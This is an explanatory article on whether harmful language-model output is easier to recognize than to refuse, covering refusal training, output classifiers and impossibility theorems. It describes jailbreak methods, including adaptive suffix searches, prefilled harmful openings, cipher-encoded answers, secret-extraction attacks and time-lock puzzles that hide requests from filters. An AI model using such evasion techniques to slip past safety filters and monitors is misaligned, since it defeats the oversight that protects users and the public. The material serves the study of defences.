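# Is Harmful Output Easier to Recognize Than to Refuse? The Generator–Verifier Gap in Language Model Safety

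## What the generator–verifier gap is, and what it means for harm

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a system produces acceptable outputs and how well it tells acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. The idea comes from computer science, where checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write a text (the completion) in reply to a user's prompt. Researchers applied the idea to these models because a model can often grade answers better than it can write them. Some safety researchers also apply it to misuse. If recognizing a harmful answer is easier than never giving one, developers might do better to add a separate check on the model's outputs than to rely on its refusals.

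### Finding an answer and checking it

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 391 takes seven divisions if one tries the primes in order, from 2 up to 17, the first that divides it evenly. Checking that 17 × 23 = 391 takes one multiplication. The difference is trivial here, but it grows quickly with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits each in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in any practical amount of time. Whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check is a famous open question, known as P versus NP. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no, though nobody has proved it. The question covers only problems whose solutions are quick to check, and for some other problems, checking a solution is harder than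 producing one.

Language models are not guaranteed to have a generator–verifier gap, so researchers have to measure it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured it under an older name, the generator–discriminator gap. They trained the same model to write summaries and to judge whether a summary had flaws, so that neither skill had the advantage of a stronger model. Then they compared the average quality of a single summary with that of the summary the model judged better out of two. Letting the model choose improved quality, both for summaries and on simpler artificial tasks, except where the models could not do the task at all. The paper lists as a limitation that evaluation is not always easier than generation.

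A formal definition comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Let f be the generator and g the verifier, which may be the same model. A utility u(x, y) records how good answer y is for prompt x, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and J(f) is the average utility of f's answers over the prompts of a task. The verifier has no access to u and gives each answer a score of its own. Now make the answers that g scores highly more probable and the others less so or, in the simplest case, throw away everything below a threshold. Call the resulting generator f′. Then

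gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose a model proposes the right factors of 391 one time in ten. A verifier that multiplies the proposed factors discards every wrong answer, so J rises from 0.1 to 1 and the gap is 0.9. If the verifier instead accepts answers at random, J stays at 0.1 and the gap is zero.

Real models give less tidy results. Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) solved small sudoku puzzles about 9% of the time, and that filtering its answers through its own checks added 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a sudoku grid is easier than solving one. On trivia questions, even the largest model's gap stayed below one point, probably because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor recognize it. When they paired different models, the gap was larger with more capable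 verifiers and smaller with more capable generators. This matters for safety because the usual proposal is to have a small verifier check a large model's output.

Models sometimes show a gap on factual questions. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When the question already contained a score, the model accepted a right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These numbers slightly overstate the advantage of verification, because a blind guess is right 50% of the time on a yes/no question and almost never on a basketball score. A fairer comparison is their hypothetical dispute between two fans, one of whom has the score right. If the model checks both claims, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time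 and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or rejects both.

The term also has a second, nearly opposite use. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as how often at least one of several sampled answers is right, minus how often the verifier picks a right one. A large gap in this sense means that the verifier is too weak, while in Song and colleagues' sense it means that the verifier can help.

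### From correct answers to harmless ones

In safety, the requirement is that outputs be harmless rather than correct. A generator G, the model that answers the user, is safe only if G(x) is harmless for every prompt x that anyone thinks of. Since models choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can produce different completions, and every completion the model is at all likely to write must be harmless. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour may appear in only some of the completions to the same prompt, so testing one completion per prompt understates the risk.

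A verifier V instead receives one completion y, with or without the prompt x, and labels it harmful or harmless. V may be a separate model or G itself under another prompt. Its labels are right or wrong only relative to some definition of harm, and *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) treats writing that definition and enforcing it as separate problems.

The combined system releases G(x) if V accepts it and refuses otherwise. For a given prompt, the chance that harm reaches the user is the chance that G writes something harmful times the chance that V accepts that harmful output. If G writes something harmful once in a hundred times and V misses one in twenty of those outputs, harm gets through once in two thousand times. The miss rate in this calculation is V's rate on the harmful completions that G produces, which may differ from its rate on harmful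 text in general.

V can only hold text back, so adding it to an unchanged G never makes the output more harmful. The stronger claim, that V is easier to make reliable than G, is disputed.

Systems of this kind are in wide use. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, the user gets an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of approved users got the same underlying model, named Mythos 5, with some of the classifiers removed. In effect, Anthropic vouches to the general public for the safety of the generator and classifiers together, not the generator alone. Anthropic's help pages describe the same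 checks on the later Fable 5.1.

### Where the analogy is loose

Factoring is hard because the factors are hard to find, but a refusal is easy to produce. "I can't help with that" is a harmless completion to almost any prompt, and a program that always prints it meets the safety condition for G, though it is useless. The hard part for the generator is refusing all the right prompts and no others, which is itself a recognition problem. Rejecting everything would likewise make the verifier safe but useless.

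So the contrast between finding and checking carries over only in part. G and V still differ in the text available to them and in their other tasks. G largely settles whether to comply before the answer exists, and the same network also has to handle unrelated requests, such as writing code and cover letters. V reads the answer, or whatever has been written so far, and has no other task.

Developers have mostly worked on G. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal training, which teaches the generator itself to decline harmful requests, as the most common approach to safety. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) consider this training brittle because it teaches the model to either accept or refuse a prompt according to what the user seems to intend, and teaches it little about what makes an output unsafe. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal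 training, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. The requests differed in explicitness, which is how plainly a text states its harmful aim. Their remedy makes the verifier's question, whether an output is harmful, part of the generator's training. It rewards the model for the product of its output's helpfulness and safety scores, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is.

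Wording can mislead a verifier too. The word-based detectors in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling* relied heavily on phrasing typical of instructions and did not directly capture harmful intent.

A jailbreak is a prompt or prompting strategy that gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. They reason that a non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon needs reliable answers to many questions and cannot tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use.

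There is some evidence that a model can recognize harm that it fails to refuse. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) notes that models under attack sometimes write out the harmful answer and then append a disclaimer. The paper's explanation is that the model detects the harm throughout, but its tendency to continue text fluently keeps it generating. The disclaimer alone is weak evidence, since a model could have learned to attach warnings to certain topics as a matter of style.

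### What a verifier reads, and how it errs

An input classifier reads only the prompt and can block a request before G writes anything. An output classifier reads only the completion. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built uses the text so far to score how likely the whole completion is to be harmful, and the system stops the completion once the score passes a threshold. That last step can fail even when the classifier works. In their tests, one apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text.

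Some completions are hard to interpret without their prompt. "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" could be advice about baking or about poisoning someone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the completion together with its prompt. The paper introduced it after attackers had got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent words, which left nothing harmful for an output classifier to detect.

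Two numbers measure how well any of these verifiers performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic tells Fable 5 customers that it put robustness first when tuning the safeguards, and that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them as a result. Even a low rate produces many refusals at scale. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, nearly all of them presumably of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million.

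### Four meanings of "easier"

The claim that harmful output is easier to recognize than to refuse can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A claim about the gap can be about average accuracy, meaning which system makes fewer mistakes on a fixed set of prompts or completions. Sharma and colleagues tested jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the system with classifiers refused over 95%. This comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because people design jailbreaks specifically to get past a model's own refusals.

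Reliability against an attacker is different, because attackers do not draw their prompts from a collection. A verifier with 99% recall stops 99 of 100 harmful completions picked at random, but an attacker who works out what the missed completions have in common can get through repeatedly. This kind of reliability should therefore be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, and measured by how much effort it takes to break the defence. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours in total. A judge, meaning a language model that grades completions for harm, scored the results, and no single attack got all eight test questions answered in detail comparable to an undefended model's answers.

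The factoring example is most likely to mislead about computation, since one multiplication against seven divisions suggests that checking takes almost none. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Moving to an exchange classifier then increased the computation used by the safeguards by about half. Cunningham and colleagues cut that by a factor of 40. Their main change was to screen all traffic with a classifier that reuses the model's own internal computations and adds very little of its own, passing only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Outside safety, verification can take far more computation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite work in which it needed 10 to 128 times the computation per question before it beat a simple majority vote among the model's answers.

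Last, a verifier may be easier to train. Sharma and colleagues write rules for permitted and forbidden content, have a language model produce examples of both, and train the classifiers on those examples. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the generator. Davidson and colleagues offer indirect support. They trained open models from four families on invented facts, and the models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. But each fact was a single statement with one right answer, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and questions of harm are seldom so clear-cut.

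## The case that recognizing a harmful answer is easier than never giving one

The simplest argument for checking outputs is that many different requests can lead to roughly the same harmful text. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent can ask for them outright, in any language, or ask for a chemistry lecture, a scene in a thriller or corrections to a botched draft. The generator has to refuse every such request, including the ones nobody has thought of yet, while a verifier only has to recognize the text, regardless of how the user asked for it.

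Developers cannot test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts can be thousands of times longer. There are endlessly many harmful answers too, since anyone can reword a recipe. The argument therefore works only if the answers also have more in common than the prompts do. This seems plausible for instructions. A recipe that works has to convey the ingredients and steps in some form, while a prompt only has to get the model to write it.

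Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove a version of this for models that might leak protected content. They fix a set of permitted prompts and a fast test J that labels any output as a leak or not. If someone supplies a prompt that makes the model leak, one run of the model and one run of J confirm it. Confirming that no prompt leaks is much harder. For models that always give the same answer to the same prompt, this problem is co-NP-complete, so unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some leak-free models have no short proof that they are leak-free. An output filter that runs J on every output and withholds the leaks avoids the problem, because no prompt can then get a leak past the filter and nobody has to examine the prompts.

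The theorem is about the worst case in a very general class of models, and Feng and Stiller also describe simplified models that can feasibly be certified. Their experiments are closer to what a developer faces. They planted secrets in models and recorded the responses to 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 cases the model leaked on at least one prompt, and testing a random 256 of the 4,096 would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases. The filter's guarantee is only as good as J, and a leak that no fast test can decode falls outside their model.

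### Committing to an answer early

A generator writes from left to right, and a text that begins as an answer tends to continue as one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training in models of the time changed little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Meta's small open model Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

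Whether the models refused depended mostly on that opening. The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they began the safety-trained models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They also compared the predictions of the versions with and without safety training at each token of harmful answers, and found that most of the difference was at the very start.

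Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example refusals for models refuse from the first word, because it would be odd to start a harmful answer and then decline. Reinforcement learning does not correct this, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. Later papers look for the cause in the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive a stronger training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same concentration on early tokens from what it calls autoregressive consistency, roughly the tendency of a text to continue as it began.

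A verifier has made no such commitment, and it usually has more text to judge. Some evidence suggests that the extra text helps. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens a model's turn, inserted it partway through harmful answers, and examined the model's internal state at that point. The longer the harmful answer was by then, the more clearly this state distinguished it from harmless text.

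The early-commitment argument depends on how models are trained, which developers can at least partly change. Qi and colleagues made their model more robust by training it on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but its remedy is to have the model write an assessment of the request before it replies, so that the decision still comes early but is based on that assessment.

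Training could not remove all of the generator's disadvantage. An answer can turn harmful late, and a generator producing token 50 has no access to token 500. A classifier that scores the text as it streams to the user also lacks the later tokens until the answer ends, so only a verifier that checks the complete answer before the user sees any of it has the full advantage.

### Reaching the verifier through the generator

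An attacker writes the generator's input but can influence an output classifier only through the text the generator produces. The attacker's prompt must therefore make the generator produce text that is harmful enough to be useful but looks harmless to the classifier. A string that confuses the classifier works only if the generator reproduces it accurately. This makes attacks harder, but they are still possible because generators follow instructions about style and wording, so an attacker can ask the generator to disguise the harmful content.

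The general argument tends to obscure a trade-off between giving a verifier context and protecting it from the attacker. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) suggests that output filters may be easier to design than prompt filters because they have more information, and the output filter in that paper reads the prompt as well as the answer. But the attacker wrote the prompt, so an exchange classifier, which reads both, loses some of the protection that a classifier gets from reading only the completion.

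Filters catch much of what gets past models. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested known jailbreak techniques against whole systems, with filters on the input and the output, and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the attacks were aimed at the models' refusals rather than the filters, and a developer who deploys only one filter won't always have the one that works best against a given attack.

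### The Purple Problem

When a jailbreak succeeds, it is often unclear whether the developers had the wrong idea of which outputs are harmful or had the right idea but the model did not stick to it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) designed an experiment to separate these two failures in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, which later became *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They write D* for the set of outputs that really are unsafe and D̂ for the set that a defence treats as unsafe. The definition fails if an attacker finds an output that is in D* but not in D̂, and enforcement fails if the attacker gets the system to produce an output in D̂.

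For real harms, the two sets never quite match. Kim and colleagues therefore chose a rule for which they do. It counts an output as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple", so any failure is a failure to enforce the rule.

They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on topics from fairy tales to basketball, and kept 285 for the final test. The generators were three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-IT (a version of the first Llama trained to follow instructions), Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The attacker had full access to the models, including their weights, and knew which defence was in place.

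The first defence was fine-tuning by direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here the preferred answer avoided the word and the other contained it. After fine-tuning, all three models avoided the word on all 285 ordinary test questions. For example, when asked what red and blue make, Llama-IT replied that they give a color intermediate between the two.

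Kim and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned models with a search program that looked for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a question, that would make the models begin their answer with "Purple". With the gibberish-like suffixes it found, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues then tried adversarial training, adding 20 such suffixes to half of the training questions and training the models again. The retrained models again avoided the word 100% of the time when tested on ten other suffixes from the same search. But when the attacker ran a new search on the retrained models, the rates fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

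Input defences did little better. One had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt to break up any suffix. Another put examples of refusals before the question. A third rejected prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, as it usually does to gibberish. Each defence stopped some or all of the original suffixes, but the researchers found an adaptive attack against each one. The table shows the percentage of the time that the systems avoided the word.

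| Defence | Attack | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary questions | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | Ordinary questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | Optimized suffixes | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | Other suffixes from the same search | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | Adaptive suffixes | 8.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| DPO and paraphrasing | Adaptive attack | 10.2 | 37.5 | 17.9 |
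| DPO and example refusals | Adaptive attack | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| DPO and perplexity filter | Adaptive attack | 0 | 6.7 | 24.2 |
| String check on the output | Any | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row did not need an experiment, because a program that searches each output for the two spellings and rejects any that contains either enforces the rule perfectly, whatever the prompt. The paper acknowledges that such a system may have to generate several answers before one passes, and that it cannot show the user an answer while the model is still writing it.

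Each round of fine-tuning made the attack require more computation, but none stopped it. For the original Llama-IT, the search needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 steps. After DPO it needed 100 tokens and 500 steps, and after adversarial training 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem*, a workshop version of the paper, states in its abstract that the defences fail under adaptive attacks "and increasing compute". More training data would probably not have changed this. A tenth of the data was enough to reach 100% on ordinary questions, and for Llama-IT a longer search overcame the defence at every size of training set.

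Adversarial training also made the models less reliable in French. Before it, the models fine-tuned with DPO avoided the French word "violet" at least 98% of the time when the researchers translated the questions into French, though nobody had trained them to. After adversarial training, the rates fell to 68.1%, 24.6% and 73.3%. Fixing one weakness had apparently created another, as one would expect if there are too many possible prompts to cover with training examples.

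Llama-2-chat's 7.7% is less damning than it seems. After adversarial training, the model withstood the search unless the attacker removed the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Someone who runs their own copy of the model can do this, but a person typing into a hosted chatbot normally cannot. With the template in place, the search produced at most odd capitalizations such as "PUrPLE". The rule counts those outputs as safe, and the string check would also have let them through, though any reader would recognize the word. So even when a problem is built to have a perfect definition, an attack can expose a small gap between the definition and its intent.

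### What happens with a real definition of harm

The verifier in this experiment had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the definition as a line of code, while the generators had to learn the same rule from examples. A verifier for chemical weapons or fraud would also have to learn its rule, and an attacker could then search for its mistakes much as Kim and colleagues searched for the generators'. The experiment did not include a learned verifier, so it does not show how well one would withstand such a search. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues more generally that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize, and that the cases worth studying are those where harmful outputs are hard to recognize.

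Kim and colleagues reply that a flawed definition hurts every defence that relies on it, and that an output filter inherits only those flaws, while fine-tuning and input filters also fail to enforce the definition reliably. Their results fit this argument, but they concede one exception, which is that fine-tuning might generalize past a gap in the definition, where a filter would apply the definition literally.

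They also tested output filtering on real benchmarks. One of these, DecodingTrust, is a collection of tests that includes prompts likely to draw toxic language out of a model. With filtering, the measured toxicity fell to 0. This was guaranteed, because the same automatic tool did the filtering and the scoring, so it removed anything it would have scored as toxic. Any toxic text the tool failed to recognize would pass the filter and then be scored as non-toxic.

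A second test shows how an ill-suited definition can lead a classifier to reject harmless answers. Kim and colleagues took the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used it to filter answers to 300 ordinary reading-comprehension questions. It rejected 64.3% of one model's answers. The model's F1 score, which measures how far its answers overlap with the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 51.7 to 16.8. The classifier labelled a quarterback's rating as harmful, along with "Switzerland and the Netherlands", an answer to a question about where the first Huguenot emigrants went. Rejecting 64.3% of the answers at random would have lowered F1 to about 18.5, so the classifier was no better than chance at keeping good answers.

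HarmBench's developers trained the classifier to grade the results of attacks, not to screen homework questions, so its blocking of two thirds of harmless text is not typical of output filters. Filters that developers build for ordinary traffic have far lower false-positive rates. But the test undercuts the paper's claim that output filtering leaves a model's usefulness intact. The claim is true of the string check, but it is true of other filters only to the extent that they let harmless answers through.

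A password is probably the closest equivalent to a forbidden word outside the laboratory. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in the instructions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and adapted to the replies. Every defence that told the model to keep the secrets failed within 277 rounds. Screening the prompts with fixed patterns and a language model failed first, in round 39. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, and the other defences were also running in half of those attacks.

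As with DecodingTrust, the test's design largely guaranteed this result, because substring matching did both the filtering and the scoring. The paper acknowledges that both would miss a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded. Most of its authors also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. One result fits poorly with the headline finding. With all the other defences combined and the filter removed, the worst of 5,000 attacks scored 0.1. Reproducing a single secret word for word would have scored 0.3, so by the paper's own measure, no secrets leaked without the filter either.

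### Which meaning of "easier" this supports

The Purple Problem supports the claim about reliability against an attacker, provided the verifier has a good definition. It gives no evidence of a gap in average accuracy, because the fine-tuned models scored 100% on ordinary questions, as the string check would have. The string check also needs no training and very little compute, but only because the rule is so simple. A classifier that has to recognize weapons recipes would need training and more compute.

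Among real harms, explicit instructions for doing something harmful, such as the steps for making a particular poison, come closest to the conditions of the experiment. Kim and colleagues limit their argument to text that is harmful whatever the prompt, and a working recipe for a nerve agent is harmful whether a novelist or a terrorist asked for it. Very different prompts lead to such a recipe. Experts can say in advance, at least roughly, which substances and steps it would have to mention, so D̂ can come fairly close to D*.

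Rough evidence suggests that plainly harmful requests rarely lead to answers of this kind. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) describes a check that reads only the output. It has the model repeat its own answer and treats a failure to do so as a sign of harm. In a set of 520 examples, only 4 paired a harmful request with an answer that looked harmless on its own. The paper judged these too few to justify filtering prompts as well, since two filters that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items would together flag nearly 4% if they err independently. The set consists of blunt requests, though, so its share of misleading answers is weak evidence about the requests a careful attacker would make.

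A fake product review is one of the exceptions because it can be word for word the same as a real one, and only the request shows that it is fake. Malware is difficult for another reason, which Kim and colleagues themselves mention. The output contains all the harmful code, but it can take an expert to say what makes it unsafe.

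## The case that recognition has no general advantage

The theoretical case against verifiers also starts with malware. Even when all of a program's code is visible, it can be unclear what the code will do. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues connect this problem to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

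No algorithm can perfectly detect programs that delete the user's files. Suppose such a detector existed. For any program P that leaves files alone, one could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the user's files if P finishes. The new program deletes files if and only if P finishes, so the detector could be used to determine whether any such P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

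Language models write code and follow instructions that amount to code, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter on prompts or completions can reliably detect every harmful program. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models, whose inputs and outputs have limited length. As evidence that the difficulty persists in practice, they cite the long struggle to detect malware written to evade antivirus software.

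Rice's theorem rules out only a method that is always right about every program. The software newsletter *Computer Things* points out that a question with no general answer can still be answered for specific kinds of programs and inputs. A designer can also ensure that the errors the theorem makes unavoidable are false alarms, by having the filter reject every program it cannot show to be harmless. For example, a filter that accepts only programs without loops or recursion never accepts one that runs forever, but it rejects most useful software.

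Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that find true statements about programs and tools that check given statements. They show that the two tasks are equivalent if there are only finitely many possible statements. That fits the idea that you can turn a checker into a finder by trying every statement in turn. But this equivalence ignores how long each task takes, and the practical case for verifiers is mostly about effort.

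### Any permitted text could be a code

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any invertible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher. It also assumes that if a text is forbidden, so is any transformed version that the user can turn back into the original. The filter has access only to the output, not to which transformations the user can undo. Under these assumptions, the provider must permit either every text or none.

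Suppose a model can output only four strings, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids D. A user asks for D but tells the model to swap A and D before it answers. The model outputs A, which the filter permits, and the user swaps it back to get D. Because the filter cannot distinguish this user from one who wanted A, the provider has to forbid A as well. The same trick works with B and C, so the provider has to forbid every output. It can avoid this only by permitting D from the start. The general proof works the same way, using a transformation that turns a set of forbidden strings into an equally large set of permitted ones.

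In the proof, A is forbidden because some user might be decoding it, however unlikely that is. That standard would also forbid a phone book, because a suitable key decodes it into a bomb recipe of the same length. In such cases the dangerous information is mostly in the key. The user in the example would have to name D to specify the swap, and in a real case that would mean already having the forbidden text.

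Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually does not know in advance what the model would write, and so needs a general-purpose code such as encryption. Encrypted text looks like gibberish, so a filter can block it by refusing whatever it cannot read. But then programmers and others with good reasons to ask for encoded text can no longer get it.

The assumption that models can apply any transformation was also doubtful in 2023, when models often made arithmetic mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools to fix this, since a model that can run code can encrypt its answer exactly. Without tools, a model that has to compose its answer in cipher may write a worse one.

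The theorem does not apply to a filter that reads the prompt along with the output, because the prompt may reveal the code. Cunningham and colleagues built such a filter, their exchange classifier, in response to word substitutions, which are a simple invertible transformation. Rice's theorem still rules out a perfect filter of this kind, because the prompt can define the code with a program.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. In theory, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time even through a filter that permits only two outputs. Anthropic's decision to reserve a less restricted version of its model for approved users is an example of an access control.

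### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that coded text can look like an ordinary prompt, so refusing gibberish won't always catch it. Their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, is the published version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

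r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the result of squaring r, then squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, nobody knows how to skip steps or to speed them up much by sharing them among many computers. The setter, who knows the primes, has a shortcut. If n is 391 and t is 1,000, a solver needs 1,000 squarings. The setter knows that 391 = 17 × 23 and can therefore replace the exponent by its remainder after division by 16 × 22 = 352. That remainder is 320, so r^320 gives the same answer, and the setter needs about two dozen operations in total. For r = 2 the answer is 324. Real puzzles use primes so large that a solver cannot recover them from n.

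To hide a harmful request, the attacker starts with G, a language model that imitates ordinary users and writes harmless prompts. G chooses its words partly at random, using a string of random bits. The attacker replaces these bits with a string that contains a time-lock puzzle and the harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. The new string looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompt reads like any other from G. The receiving model, M′, recovers the string from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle has almost no chance of telling this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the prompt through or reject ordinary prompts too.

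The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved, and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide one. It also applies only to filters much weaker than the model. If the model takes t steps, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would rule out filters that take well under a million steps, but not one that takes a tenth as many steps as the model. Ball and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than leading chatbots, but a difference in size of ten or a hundred times may not be large enough for the theorem to apply.

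M′ is also an unusual model. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, the notes to an MIT lecture by one of the paper's authors, stress that the theorem shows that, for any model, someone could build a malicious version that looks for hidden puzzles and answers what it finds. It does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. The result matters most to an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a model it cannot inspect. Ball and colleagues have this case in mind and recommend giving auditors access to model weights. A developer that filters its own model is in a better position. For instance, the first-stage classifier of Cunningham and colleagues, which needs little compute, reads the model's internal computations, so it is not an external filter of the kind the theorem covers.

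Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as the paraphrasing defence in the Purple Problem did. If a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting, so can a hidden signal that triggers misbehaviour. This version of the result requires the attacker and the model to actually collude, because they must share a secret key.

Their theorem about output filters lets the filter read both the prompt and the answer, and use more computation than the model. But it also allows a definition of harm that takes vastly more computation to apply than the filter has. The proof hides a puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking answer, and defines the answer as harmful if solving the puzzle reveals a harmful message. No efficient filter can then tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The paper's more realistic example is a business plan that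 cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

For misuse, however, someone must be able to unlock the message. An easier puzzle would allow this if, for example, a user could work on it for a day while a filter had only seconds. The theorem then covers only filters with far less computing power than the user, and it still requires a model built to write puzzles into its answers. It does not apply to a poison recipe in plain English, whose harm is easy to see.

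The paper also reports experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two small filters from 2024, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79%. The filters guarded models that had been modified to answer harmful questions. Of the answers to the prompts that got through, Llama Guard passed 59% to 67% and ShieldGemma 83% to 90%, although these figures include harmless answers. When the researchers encoded the prompts and had the model decode them first, Llama Guard let through 66% to 88%, depending on the code.

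Ball and colleagues attribute this increase to the filter's limited computing power. But the conversation they showed the filter also contained the decoded request in plain text, so the filter did not need to decode anything. Its failures show that it was easy to mislead, not that it lacked the computation to find the request.

### When an adversary chooses what to check

Alignment researchers have argued for years on LessWrong, an online forum, about whether verification is generally easier than generation. Critics of this principle point out that writing a program that halts is trivial, while no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. On this view, verification seems easier than generation because people tend to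 think of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

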